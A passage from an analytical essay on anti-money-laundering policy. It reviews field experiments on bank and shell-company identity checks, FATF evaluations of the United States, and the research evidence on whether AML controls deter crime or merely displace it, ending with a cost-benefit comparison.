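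The difference matters because bad results have two possible explanations. Banks may do everything the law requires and still miss launderers because launderers' accounts look like everyone else's. The flaw would then lie in deputization itself, and stricter enforcement would only add to its cost. Or banks may skip much of the work, in which case governments have never fully tried deputization and stricter enforcement might help.

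The second explanation is a weaker defence than it may seem. Governments have had about three decades to make banks check their customers. One of Kraakman's conditions for using gatekeepers is that legal rules can induce them to do the job at reasonable cost, so deputization fails if no realistic penalty can achieve that.

Even perfect compliance would not prove that the rules work. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2020) point out in *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* that governments may agree only to rules that match what they would have done anyway. Banks may also comply by doing what they would have done anyway, as Cole's bank would have asked for his name without any law. The ideal test would be to impose the rules on some randomly chosen firms and not on others. Researchers can't do that, so these three political scientists sent firms randomly varied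 requests and recorded how they responded.

### Requests for anonymous companies

Their first experiment tested corporate service providers, the firms that form companies for clients. Cole could have used one to create Harbour Tile, a shell company (one with no real business). International rules require providers to collect proof of a customer's identity so that a criminal can't hide behind the company's name.

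Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies confidentially. They approached 1,264 firms in 182 countries, according to their early article on the project, *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (2013). *Global Shell Games* (2014) reports on the full project, in which they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 providers.

The emails described different kinds of customer, and the researchers randomly chose which email each provider received. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014) compares this to a drug trial, in which random assignment makes the groups alike in every respect except the treatment. If providers treat one kind of customer differently by more than chance would explain, the description in the email must have caused the difference.

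IFC Review's *Global Shell Games* found that, of the providers that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for certified identity documents and 22 per cent did not ask for any identity documents. It also gives a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer must approach to be offered a company without being asked for documents. If 5 per cent of approaches succeed, the count is 1 divided by 0.05, or 20.

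A rate that low would still give criminals easy access. Someone who emails 20 providers, each with a 5 per cent chance of making such an offer, has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one. Sending 60 emails raises the chance to 95 per cent and costs almost nothing. Improving the average provider therefore helps little if a few careless ones remain easy to find.

Some customer descriptions did change how providers behaved. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that providers were less likely to follow the rules when offered a premium. When the customer showed signs of a corruption risk, fewer providers replied, but fewer complied too. The drop in compliance is less alarming if the researchers measured it as a share of all emails, because a provider that doesn't reply can't ask for documents. If they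 measured it as a share of replies, the comparison could be skewed, because the corruption risk may have put off the more careful providers.

Mentioning international law in the email had no significant effect, although a sentence in a stranger's email is a poor test of what proper training would achieve. Many providers may not have known the international rules, since a later survey found that only 30 per cent had been briefed on them, while the rest knew only their national law. In the United States and some other countries, no regulator supervised these firms. Their poor record therefore mostly reflects governments' failure to put deputization into practice.

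### Requests for bank accounts

Banks are a better test because supervisors inspect them and can fine them heavily. In the second experiment ("Banking bad?", *American Journal of Political Science*, 2025), the researchers legally formed 12 companies and asked banks around the world to open accounts for them.

The researchers took every bank's headquarters and a random sample of branches from the list kept by SWIFT, which runs the message system for international bank transfers. They found email addresses for about 5,000 of these and wrote to each three times, at least three months apart, for a total of about 15,000 approaches. They also wrote once to each of about 7,000 intermediary firms that help customers open accounts.

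Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, an earlier version of the paper, describe the emails. In each one, a researcher wrote on behalf of a consultancy that wanted an account for international transfers. The researcher asked what an account would cost, how long it would take to open and what documents the bank would need. The researchers varied three things:

| What varied | Versions | What it tested |
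|---|---|---|
| Where the company was formed | Australia or New Zealand for comparison; Papua New Guinea or Bangladesh for corruption; Pakistan for terrorism; the British Virgin Islands or Seychelles for tax evasion; also Britain, Delaware and California | Response to risk |
| Recent business | More than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million | Response to reward |
| Wording | Mentions of international standards, penalties, norms or national rules, or a demand for secrecy, alone or combined | Response to information and to a warning sign |

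Under the FATF's risk-based approach, a bank should examine high-risk customers more closely than others and turn some of them away. Before the results were in, 116 scholars of international political economy predicted how banks would respond to each version. On average, they expected banks to be highly sensitive to risk.

Findley and colleagues conclude in the published article that banks respond moderately to risk, though the effects are small, and don't respond to reward. The 2021 version was harsher, calling banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". In their summary for the journal, *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman write that banks "only marginally differentiated" between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all, in whether they replied, offered an account or properly identified the owner.

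Terrorism risk had the clearest effect. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, an investigative journalism network's account of the earlier version, reports that significantly more banks ignored requests that carried this risk and that more refused them. Companies from the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles got about as many replies as others, but the banks that answered them were less likely to follow the identification rules. When banks reacted to risk, they tended to accept or reject the company outright rather than examine it more closely, and rejecting a company is also cheaper than monitoring it.

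About a third of the banks and other firms that asked for documents did not say that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner. Cole could have satisfied such a bank by sending an assistant's passport.

### How much the experiment can show

The finding of no effect is informative because the study was large. If larger revenues had made banks much keener to reply, the researchers would almost certainly have noticed. Suppose they divided the 15,000 emails equally among the 12 companies and a quarter of the emails drew replies. The margin of error would then be about 3.4 percentage points when comparing the reply rates of two companies, and about 1.7 points when comparing two levels of revenue, with 5,000 emails each.

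The evidence on identity checks is weaker, because only banks that reply can ask for documents. With about 310 replies for each company, the margin of error would be around 8 points, so a moderate difference in how carefully banks check two companies could easily go unnoticed.

Low reply rates also make it hard to tell why a bank didn't answer. Before the experiment, the researchers sent banks a harmless enquiry about their services, and about 75 per cent did not reply. A bank that ignores the Pakistani company may have judged it too risky, or may never have read the email. Random assignment solves part of the problem, because banks that ignore every email do so whichever company writes. If the Pakistani company gets fewer replies, its risk profile is the likely reason. But the number of unanswered emails doesn't measure how many risky customers banks screen out.

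A bank that replies encouragingly and asks for little in its first email may still demand a passport and proof of ownership before it opens an account or accepts a deposit. Findley and colleagues planned a further study in which they would also test these later checks, by opening accounts and sending transfers between them. They defend the use of email by citing a US Senate investigation that documented the practice in over 20,000 accounts at a single bank.

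Another difficulty is that the researchers used their real names to avoid lying to banks, which can be a crime. One of them was the companies' true owner, and the $30 million was his actual revenue from research grants. A bank that looked him up would have found a political scientist, and might reasonably have worried less about where his company was registered. An unexpected email from a foreign consultancy may also have looked so odd in every version that changing the country made little difference. And banks may not have believed the revenue figures.

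Because of these limits, the experiment is better evidence of how banks sort enquiries than of how many launderers end up with accounts. At the first enquiry, it found no sign that banks bend the rules for profitable customers, although critics of deputization often assume that they do. Company-formation agents did comply less when offered a premium, but that offered them extra money directly, while a bank learned only that the company had large revenues.

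### Why banks might not respond to risk

Findley and colleagues favour an explanation based on routine. Large banks write manuals and checklists so that employees treat customers consistently, but the risk-based approach requires them to judge each customer separately. An employee who sends every enquirer the same template will not respond to differences in risk or reward. If this explanation is right, threatening banks with larger fines may lengthen the checklists without improving employees' judgement.

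One of their results fits this explanation badly. They expected small intermediary firms to respond more to risk than banks do, because these firms have fewer routines. According to ICIJ, they responded even less. A simpler explanation is that banks pay some attention to risk because supervisors may punish them, and intermediaries pay less because hardly anyone will punish them. If so, enforcement has some effect, though not much. The comparison is not conclusive, because the researchers had no complete list of intermediaries to sample from and found them through internet searches.

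### What the Bank of America case shows

In October 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America, the country's second-largest bank. The penalties were the third-largest in the Treasury's history and a record for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks. The authorities found both anti-money-laundering failures and sanctions violations, according to a news item listed in AMLP Forum's *FATF maintains its call for action on Iran, North Korea and Myanmar*. The case therefore involves duties to monitor and report customers and a duty not to deal with certain people at all.

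A bank of this size has every resource it needs to comply, so the case shows that a large compliance department does not guarantee compliance. It is also evidence that banks can fail even under the threat of punishment, since American authorities had been imposing heavy AML penalties for well over a decade before this one.

But enforcement cases are poor evidence about the typical bank. Authorities investigate where they already suspect a problem, and a bank whose failures nobody discovers never appears in the record. The GAO's cost study, which left out recently penalised banks, had the opposite bias. A very large bank can also commit thousands of violations and still make fewer mistakes per payment than a small one, because it handles so many more payments.

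The number and size of penalties also depend on policy and on a few big cases. The sum imposed on Bank of America equals almost a quarter of all the AML penalties that the US government assessed between 2009 and 2015, though part of it concerns sanctions. Morrison Foerster reports that enforcement agencies still focus on wilful misconduct, while regulators propose to overlook isolated technical failures. A fall in penalties over the next few years could therefore mean that banks have improved or that the government has become more lenient.

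Findley and colleagues cite a survey of banks that the British regulator published in 2011. Its results are old, but they are much stronger evidence of widespread neglect than any single fine, because the survey also covered banks that nobody had accused of anything. Over half of the banks had failed to make the required extra checks on high-risk customers, and some explained that the customers were "very nice". A third did not establish who really owned a corporate account even when the risk of laundering was very high.

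### How the FATF grades countries

The FATF tries to judge whole countries in its mutual evaluations. Assessors from other countries and international bodies grade each country's laws against the FATF's 40 Recommendations, from compliant to non-compliant. They separately grade effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 "immediate outcomes", the key goals a working system should achieve. These outcomes include good supervision of banks, useful financial intelligence, recovery of criminal assets and reliable information about who owns companies.

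Countries have been much better at passing laws against money laundering than at making them work. According to FATF figures reported by CoinGeek, 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the Recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but the figure for effectiveness was only 21 per cent.

FATF published its latest evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026, based on a visit in March. The US scored high or substantial on nine of the eleven outcomes and low on the other two. The table compares this evaluation with the previous one, *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (FATF, 2016), and with a review of the law alone, *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (FATF, 2024).

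| US grade | 2016 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes graded high or substantial | 8 of 11 | Not graded | 9 of 11 |
| Outcomes graded moderate | 2 | Not graded | 0 |
| Outcomes graded low | 1 | Not graded | 2 |
| Effectiveness on company ownership | Low | Not graded | Low |
| Law on company ownership | Non-compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant |

The rise from eight good grades to nine is not clear evidence of progress, because the FATF reorganised two of the outcomes between the evaluations. In 2016 it graded banks together with lawyers, accountants and similar professions, and in 2026 it graded them separately. Supervision of banks now gets a good grade, while supervision of the professions gets a low one.

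*FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) explains that lawyers, accountants, estate agents and firms that form companies still have no comprehensive AML duties in the United States. Cole could therefore have formed Harbour Tile through a firm with no such duty to ask who he was, leaving the bank as the first gatekeeper to check him. The low grade for these professions reflects the missing duties, so it can't show whether American lawyers would make good gatekeepers if the law required it.

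The US grades on company ownership show that a law may change little in practice. The US improved from non-compliant to largely compliant in 2024, the year companies began reporting their owners to FinCEN. The government then exempted American companies, which also deprived banks of a database they had hoped to use (Sanneh, 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*). The rule was meant to cover 32 million companies, but the FATF estimates that it now applies to only 11,667 foreign ones a year. Assessors accepted that investigators can identify owners in complex cases, but found that scattered information and slow access prevent them from doing so systematically.

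Both supporters and critics of the American system can quote this evaluation. On 6 November, before the evaluation was published, the Treasury issued a statement with a headline about the FATF recognising the US system's effectiveness. Pycraft notes that the FATF, in its summary, describes the system as "mature and highly capable" but also finds "material deficiencies" in company ownership and the regulation of gatekeepers. Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, reports the same evaluation as a finding that the US is falling short. The US now faces enhanced follow-up, the stricter of the FATF's two review tracks, and has three years to complete a list of actions. This does not put it on the FATF's "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring.

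The Bank of America penalties came in the same month that the FATF adopted its report. They are compatible with a good grade for bank supervision, because supervisors who find and punish a serious failure are doing their job. The same case can still count against the country's banks.

### Whether the grades measure results

Critics of the FATF object that its effectiveness grades mostly measure how active officials are. Assessors would ideally estimate how much laundering or serious crime a country's system prevents, but no country has credible figures for this, so they look at work such as inspecting banks, opening investigations and confiscating assets. A country that does a lot of this work can get a good grade whether or not launderers find it harder to operate. Without consistent data, a country with a bad grade can also complain that the assessors relied on impressions or politics.

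The FATF listed asset recovery among the United States' strengths, although American forfeitures in 2014 came to only about 1.2 per cent of estimated criminal income. The grade may still be fair as a comparison, because most countries seem to recover even less, but it does not mean that the United States recovers much of its criminal money.

The FATF argues that its grades test more than the law. FATF (2026) describes its evaluations as assessments of both effectiveness and compliance, and under the current round each country also receives a list of required actions with a deadline. The large gap between its figures for law and for effectiveness supports this argument, since assessors who only counted statutes would not have found one. But the gap does not resolve the objection about activity, because the effectiveness figures rest on the same judgements that critics distrust.

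Meeting the new deadlines wouldn't show whether banks carry out their duties either. On company ownership, the FATF wants the US to give federal authorities timely access to accurate information and to end the exemption for American owners. The government could do both without any bank becoming more likely to question a risky customer. Before each visit, assessors could measure directly whether banks question such customers by sending them test applications, much as Findley and colleagues did, and following some of the applications through to an open account.

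## Whether the system deters crime

Governments hope that criminals who can't safely use their money will commit fewer crimes to get it. This is the most ambitious aim of AML and the one with the weakest evidence. A bank that turns a launderer away has done its duty, but it hasn't necessarily prevented any crime, because the launderer may try another bank or carry the cash abroad.

### Deterrence, displacement and incapacitation

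Suppose two other men are planning the same invoice fraud as Cole. The first gives up because he thinks a bank will report him, which is deterrence. The second goes ahead but has the victim pay in cryptocurrency, which is displacement.

Cole himself commits no frauds while he is in prison, an effect criminologists call incapacitation. If a suspicious activity report (SAR) leads to a conviction that would not otherwise have happened, it can prevent crimes this way even if no criminal has heard of SARs. But incapacitation stops only people whom the courts convict, and in the drug trade somebody else may take over a jailed dealer's customers. Deterrence can also influence people the police never find, so a large effect on crime would have to come mostly from deterrence.

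### Why nobody can count prevented crimes

Prevented crimes leave no record, so to estimate their number, researchers need a comparison with somewhere that lacks anti-money-laundering controls. Almost every country has them. The FATF and its regional partners assessed 194 jurisdictions in the round of evaluations that ended in 2024 (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025, *No Country for Dirty Money?*).

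Fracassi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Chong and Lopez-de-Silanes, which found less laundering in countries with stricter rules. That correlation might exist even if the rules did nothing, because rich countries can afford better controls and also differ from poor ones in many other ways.

Official statistics can also rise when crime falls. Ferwerda points out that an increase in suspicious reports could mean that laundering has increased, that it has decreased because criminals now avoid the country, or that banks have become better at spotting it. Recorded crime figures have the same flaw. If corruption falls by 20 per cent and the police detect a 25 per cent larger share of it, the number of recorded cases doesn't change.

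Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, observes that such data problems are why the effectiveness of international standards is still poorly understood after three decades. Ferwerda's cost-benefit analysis of AML in the EU lists any reduction in laundering and any reduction in underlying crime as "unknown".

### What deterrence should look like

*The Economics of Crime and Money Laundering* (Ferwerda, 2009) models offenders as rational people who weigh the chance of being caught for laundering and the sentence for it. In this model, stricter controls discourage crime as a tax would.

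Suppose a professional launderer charges Cole 10 per cent, so he keeps 54,000 of his 60,000 dollars. If new controls make the work riskier and the launderer raises the fee to 15 per cent, Cole keeps 51,000 dollars, or 5.6 per cent less. If each 1 per cent drop in earnings reduces the number of such frauds by half a per cent, this 50 per cent rise in the fee would reduce them by only about 3 per cent.

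Offenders can also spend dirty money without laundering it. In the model in *To Launder or Not to Launder* (Haak, 2025), criminals respond to stricter policy by laundering less and spending more of their dirty money directly. Suppose a dirty dollar is worth 80 cents to Cole, because he can spend it in a nightclub but not on a house. He will never pay a launderer more than 20 per cent. If the fee starts at 10 per cent, even perfect controls on laundering can reduce the value of his proceeds only from 90 cents per dollar to 80, so laundering could stop completely while most of the crime continued.

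If deterrence works, researchers should be able to see some of the following signs:

| Sign | Why deterrence predicts it | Would displacement also produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Launderers charge more | They face a higher risk | Yes, if offenders pay the higher fee and carry on |
| Methods become costlier or clumsier | The easy routes have closed | Yes |
| Offenders use banks less | Banks refuse or report them | Yes |
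| Profit-driven crime falls where controls tighten | Crime pays less | Only if offenders commit the crimes elsewhere |

Researchers can distinguish deterrence from displacement only by finding a fall in crime, and they have to check that the crime hasn't moved to a neighbouring country. Other signs, such as the price and difficulty of laundering, are still worth checking. If neither has risen, controls can't be deterring crime by making it less profitable, though some offenders might still fear leaving evidence in bank records.

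### Prices and methods

*How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025), a research review in the journal *Crime and Justice*, found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive, even though the controls have become more comprehensive and intrusive. It did find evidence that the system helps to enforce the law against criminal enterprises. This could reduce crime by incapacitating offenders, but it isn't evidence that anyone was deterred.

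Nazzari and Reuter blame governments that left out critical parts of the system, big banks that repeatedly failed to meet their obligations, and weak supervision. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?*, which summarises their review, adds that large AML fines seem to have no effect on banks' share prices or, if anything, a positive one. Investors may be relieved that the fine wasn't larger. But if fines don't worry a bank's owners much, its controls may not do much to deter criminals.

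The blog answers the question in its title with "Not really", which is more negative than the evidence on prices supports. There could be no evidence that laundering has become more expensive because researchers tracked fees for years and saw no increase, or because hardly anyone tracked them. In 2006, Levi and Reuter had only anecdotes about prices and no better evidence on offenders' willingness to commit crimes.

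A useful price series would have to track the fee for one service, such as collecting 100,000 euros in cash in one city and paying it into an account in another. Fees for different services aren't comparable, because a launderer who bears the risk of seizure will charge more than one who doesn't. Even a clear increase might not be due to the rules. If drug sales boomed, more dealers would want help with their money, and launderers could raise their fees.

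There is more evidence on what offenders do with their money. Levi and Soudijn (2020), in *Understanding the laundering of organized crime money*, draw largely on European research that uses court files and police investigations. Most of the offenders in these studies spend large amounts of cash on enjoying themselves or use simple schemes, such as a fake loan from a relative or a business that mixes criminal money with its takings. Others use their cash to pay accomplices or finance the next shipment of cocaine. Only a few build the networks of offshore companies described in training courses.

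Police searches occasionally turn up hundreds of thousands or even millions of euros behind false walls or under floorboards. Hiding money at home is clumsy and risky, so these finds are what one would expect if bank controls were working. But Levi and Soudijn don't know how many of these offenders were avoiding the banks, since some may have wanted the cash nearby in case they had to flee. They conclude that scrutiny influences some decisions about saving and reinvesting, but with "no clear cause-effect relationship". They also raise the possibility that in some places a shortage of professional launderers stops criminal groups from expanding, which would reduce crime.

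The EU announced its fourth AML directive in 2015. *The effect of anti-money laundering policies* (Gerbrands, Unger and colleagues, 2022) analysed criminal networks and found that they used significantly more foreigners and corporate structures after the announcement. Launderers also became more central within their criminal groups. These changes suggest that offenders needed more elaborate methods and more specialist help, both of which usually cost money. The study is some of the best evidence that the rules make laundering harder, although the directive covered the whole EU, so no member state could serve as a comparison. The networks adapted by switching methods, which is a form of displacement, and the study doesn't show that they committed fewer crimes.

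### Money that left the banks

Colombia, the world's largest cocaine producer, ordered its financial institutions in 2008 to set up systems to manage laundering risk. Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2026), in *Drug money and bank lending*, used this rule to test whether drug money left the banks.

The researchers couldn't observe drug money directly, so as a proxy they used the amount of cocaine authorities had confiscated in each municipality before the rule. They then used a difference-in-differences design, comparing how deposits changed in municipalities with a lot of trafficking and in those with little. The low-trafficking municipalities show what would have happened without the rule, provided that deposits in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

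In an earlier version of the paper, Slutzky and colleagues report that deposits grew more slowly where trafficking was common. For each additional standard deviation of exposure to trafficking (roughly, a typical difference between municipalities), annual growth fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about 12 per cent of its earlier average. The decline became noticeable only 18 months after the rule took effect, when prosecutors began to receive many more laundering cases, which suggests that the rule had little effect until it was enforced.

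Banks that had relied on deposits from trafficking areas also cut their lending in places with little or no trafficking. This makes it more likely that the money left the banks rather than moving to branches elsewhere. Slutzky and colleagues call their study the first to show that AML policy can keep illegal money out of the financial system.

It does not show that trafficking fell. Traffickers could have spent the cash, hoarded it or put it into businesses. The UN estimated that Colombia produced 1,379 tonnes of cocaine in 2017, 31 per cent more than the year before. The industry clearly survived the rule, but the increase does not prove that the rule deterred no one, because production depends on many things besides banking.

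Fracassi and colleagues cite research by Gao and others suggesting that banks relax their AML efforts when profits fall, and then take on more criminal customers. This is further evidence that controls affect where criminals bank, but it doesn't show whether they affect how much crime is committed.

The FATF's public lists of non-compliant countries also affect how money moves. In a 2019 study that Fracassi and colleagues cite, the political scientist Julia Morse found that listing a country significantly reduced its cross-border liabilities, a measure of international banking business. Foreign banks that withdraw from a listed country drop honest customers along with criminals, so the reduction is only weak evidence of how much criminal money moved and no evidence of whether crime fell.

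### Money that turned up elsewhere

Some researchers have studied where displaced money goes. In *Unintended Consequences of Money-Laundering Regulations*, Colella, Maskus and Peri (2024) found that after Caribbean offshore centres tightened their rules on laundering through financial firms, business activity increased in American counties with financial links to those centres. The increase was larger among small firms, in industries at high risk of laundering and in regions with a lot of drug trafficking, as one would expect if criminals were opening front companies.

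According to a summary by Colella's university, these companies have few employees and inflated revenues. The summary also reports more cash purchases and distorted prices in the property market. *When Offshore Money Comes Home*, an account of the latest version by the research institute RFBerlin, concludes that tougher rules abroad must be combined with stronger monitoring at home.

This is the clearest evidence of displacement, but it doesn't rule out some deterrence. If criminals' holdings in the Caribbean fell by 100 million dollars and their holdings in American front companies rose by 60 million, the other 40 million might be in a third country, in cash, or missing because some crimes never took place.

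Similar economic changes can also have an innocent explanation. *The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026) examines tougher AML enforcement against American banks. In counties more exposed to laundering, small banks shrank and large ones expanded. Small establishments in those counties grew, employment and wages rose in businesses that serve local customers, and property prices increased. Ağca and colleagues regard these changes as improvements and think they fit a shift of business between banks. Yet growth in small firms and changes in property prices are also among the traces of laundering that Colella and colleagues looked for. Distinguishing laundering from legitimate growth requires evidence on the firms themselves, such as revenues too large for their staff.

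### Orders to name cash buyers of property

Until 2016 a criminal could buy an American home through a shell company without telling anyone who owned the company, if he didn't need a mortgage. FinCEN tried to close this gap by ordering title insurers, which nearly every buyer uses, to identify the beneficial owners of companies that bought homes without a mortgage. The first orders covered purchases above $1 million in Miami-Dade County and above $3 million in Manhattan. FinCEN later extended them to 22 counties and lowered the threshold to $300,000 in all of them.

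If the orders deterred launderers, companies should have made fewer cash purchases in the counties they covered. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022) tested this in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, using data on 22 million home sales between 2015 and 2019. They compared counties under an order with counties not yet under one. They also checked mortgaged purchases by individuals, which the orders shouldn't have affected.

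Collin and colleagues estimated that company cash purchases fell by about 4 per cent in the year after an order. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 18 per cent to a rise of about 12 per cent, so the result is consistent with no effect. They repeated the analysis in 144 ways, and only four gave a significant result. The first order, for Miami and Manhattan, appeared to reduce purchases. But it covered just two counties, and mortgage purchases there appeared to fall even further, though that estimate was very imprecise.

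Collin and colleagues also found no evidence that buyers changed how they bought property to avoid the disclosure orders. A buyer could have stayed anonymous by paying just under the orders' price threshold. Buyers in New York do this to avoid a tax on property sales, but the study found no such pattern for the orders. Buyers didn't switch to trusts either, although the orders didn't cover trusts. Purchases by newly formed companies and companies registered in secretive states showed no overall decline.

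An earlier study by Hundtofte and Rantala reported that cash purchases of property by companies fell by about 70 per cent. Collin and colleagues used the same property data over a longer period and concluded that this result probably came from misidentifying which buyers were companies. They cite a study of Singapore, however, which found that limits on carrying cash across the border and stricter rules for estate agents lowered the price of properties bought by people linked to offshore shell companies. But those buyers could easily have put their money into property somewhere else.

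The most likely reason for the American result is that launderers had little to fear. At the time of the study, the authorities had not publicly linked any seizure or criminal investigation to the information collected. The GAO found that FinCEN lacked adequate procedures for carrying out such orders. In Colombia, a duty to collect information also had little visible effect during the first 18 months, when nobody seemed to act on it.

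### Crime in countries under evaluation

The studies so far measure what happens to money, but Fracassi and colleagues also measured crime, using the timing of FATF evaluations. The FATF sets its schedule years in advance, mostly in the order of the previous round, so the timing of a country's evaluation doesn't depend on whether crime there is rising. Countries also make most of their reforms when they are evaluated. Their average compliance score, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by 0.34 to 0.44 points in the three years after an evaluation report, but by less than 0.1 in the roughly seven years between evaluations.

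The researchers matched each evaluated country with five others that had similar income, population and earlier compliance but weren't under evaluation at the time. They compared crime from two years before the report to four years after it. Recorded laundering cases increased by 31 per cent in the evaluated countries, though the abstract of another version gives 37 per cent. Both figures probably come from the same estimate, 0.314 on a logarithmic scale, which equals an increase of 37 per cent.

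This increase shows that countries under evaluation look harder for laundering or prosecute more of it. It doesn't mean that there was more laundering, or less. The researchers found no significant change in corruption, bribery, drug use or human trafficking, and only weak signs of an increase in fraud. Their published estimates imply the following ranges:

| Outcome | Best estimate | 95 per cent range |
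|---|---|---|
| Recorded laundering cases | +37% | +7% to +75% |
| Recorded corruption cases | −8% | −29% to +19% |
| Recorded fraud cases | +12% | −1% to +26% |
| Recorded cyber-related fraud | −4% | −26% to +24% |
| Retail price of cocaine | +2% | −4% to +8% |
| Retail price of heroin | +9% | −2% to +20% |

(These ranges treat the figures in brackets beneath the estimates as t-statistics. The paper labels them standard errors, but in that case even the laundering result would not be significant.)

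Drug prices are a useful check because they don't depend on how many criminals the police catch. If controls drove traffickers out of business, drugs should become scarcer and more expensive. Both of the drug prices studied rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and the data cover only Western Europe.

AML should work best against fraud, because the proceeds of a fraud like Cole's are already in a bank, where software can flag them, while a street dealer is paid in cash and can spend it. Yet recorded fraud seems to have risen. Better detection could explain some of the increase, though probably less than it would for laundering, because victims report many frauds themselves.

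The evaluations also seem to have reduced cross-border trade, by 3.7 per cent on average over four years. According to the other version of the paper, the reduction was mainly in goods suited to laundering through false invoices. Criminals might have used trade less, or banks might have made honest trade in those goods more expensive. But trade in the evaluated countries, relative to the comparison group, was 3.4 per cent lower two years before the report than one year before it. A change that large before the evaluation makes the small average effect less convincing, although the 10 per cent drop by the fourth year is harder to dismiss.

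### How large an effect the data could have missed

A study that finds no effect is evidence that there is none only if it would probably have detected one. The corruption data are so noisy that Fracassi and colleagues would have had an 80 per cent chance of a significant result only if evaluations had reduced recorded cases by about 31 per cent. For company cash purchases of property, the reduction would have had to be about 20 per cent. The illustrative rise in laundering fees from 10 to 15 per cent would reduce crime by around 3 per cent, which neither study could have detected.

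The property study could also have missed a real effect, because most companies that buy homes for cash are presumably honest. If launderers made one purchase in ten, the orders could have driven all of them away and the study would probably not have detected it. Collin and colleagues doubt that this happened, since journalists and FinCEN continued to find suspicious money in those counties. FinCEN reported that 37 per cent of the purchases disclosed under the orders involved someone named in a SAR. But banks tend to file SARs on large cash transfers by companies anyway, so the overlap doesn't show how many of the buyers were criminals.

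The fraud estimate is much more precise for recorded cases, where it excludes a fall of more than about 1 per cent. It excludes a similar fall in actual fraud only if detection stayed the same. If the authorities became 37 per cent better at finding fraud, as they may have done with laundering, the data would be consistent with a fall in actual fraud of as much as 28 per cent.

The evidence does rule out some large effects. The American property orders did not cut company cash purchases by close to 70 per cent, and FATF evaluations did not halve recorded corruption within four years. Criminals may take longer than four years to change their behaviour, as Fracassi and colleagues point out, and some may move their crimes to countries with weaker controls.

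All of these studies measure what happens when a government tightens existing controls. None compares a country with AML rules to a similar one without them. Introducing controls might deter far more crime than tightening them slightly, but researchers have almost nowhere left to test that because nearly every country now follows the FATF's standards.

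## Weighing the benefits against the costs

No study has measured how much crime AML prevents, so people argue about whether it is worth the money without knowing how large its main benefit is. Critics tend to treat that benefit as zero, while supporters reply that even a very small reduction in crime would justify the cost.

### The argument that the system has failed

The critics' argument runs as follows:

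1. The authorities seize very little criminal money.
2. Banks spend far more on compliance than the authorities seize.
3. Nobody has shown that the system deters crime.
4. The system is therefore not worth what it costs.

The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), which reports the findings of a summit of officials, banks and researchers, includes all three premises but concludes only that the system must show its results. Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* (2025) quotes a harsher judgment from Raymond Baker, that "total failure is just a decimal point away".

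The first two premises are true, though Pol's ratio of a hundred to one is probably too high. They support the conclusion less than they seem to, because seized money is a poor measure of what society gains. When a court confiscates Cole's 3,000 dollars, the government gains what Cole loses. Economists call this a transfer, since nobody has produced anything. The hours bank employees spend reviewing alerts are a real cost, because those people could have done other work.

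Seizures are a flawed measure of benefit, even if a criminal's loss shouldn't count and the government's 3,000 dollars is pure gain. They leave out the crimes the system prevents, and they can rise because crime has risen. If fraud doubled and seizures doubled with it, the system would seem to have improved.

The third premise is also true, but an unproven benefit may still be real. Public Accountant quotes a calculation by Peter Reuter and Edwin Truman that shows how easily researchers could miss one. High-level drug dealers, the only ones who need launderers, receive at most 25 per cent of the retail price of cocaine and heroin. If controls doubled the cost of laundering from 5 to 10 per cent of these dealers' income, which Reuter and Truman call a massive achievement, the retail price would rise by only about 1.25 per cent. Fracassi and colleagues' study of FATF evaluations was too imprecise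 to detect a change that small.

Existing studies of deterrence make some large effects unlikely but don't rule out small ones. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that AML prevents no crime, a 30 per cent chance that it prevents 2 per cent of the harm from crime, and a 10 per cent chance that it prevents 10 per cent. The expected reduction in harm is 1.6 per cent, which may or may not justify the cost, but the official would be wrong to count the benefit as zero.

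### The argument that a small effect is enough

Supporters start from the harm that crime does:

1. Profit-driven crime does enormous harm.
2. AML reduces that harm by at least a little.
3. Even a small part of an enormous harm is worth more than the system costs.

A break-even calculation shows how large the reduction would have to be. One divides the yearly cost of the system by the yearly harm from crime. Suppose, for illustration, that AML costs the world 200 billion dollars a year and that profit-driven crime does 4 trillion dollars of harm. The system then pays for itself if it reduces the harm by 5 per cent. Other assumptions, equally illustrative, give very different answers:

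| Yearly cost | Harm of $1 trillion | Harm of $2 trillion | Harm of $4 trillion | Harm of $8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| $100 billion | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| $200 billion | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| $300 billion | 30% | 15% | 7.5% | 3.8% |

The required reduction varies almost fiftyfold across the table, and nobody knows which cell is right. The cost estimates depend on vendors' surveys. The harm is even less certain, because it differs from the amount criminals earn. A drug sale can lead to a death, which is a far greater harm than the price of the drug, while stolen money still exists after the theft. If confiscation counts as a mere transfer, then so does the theft itself, and the only harm to count is the damage around it, such as fear, wasted time and spending on locks.

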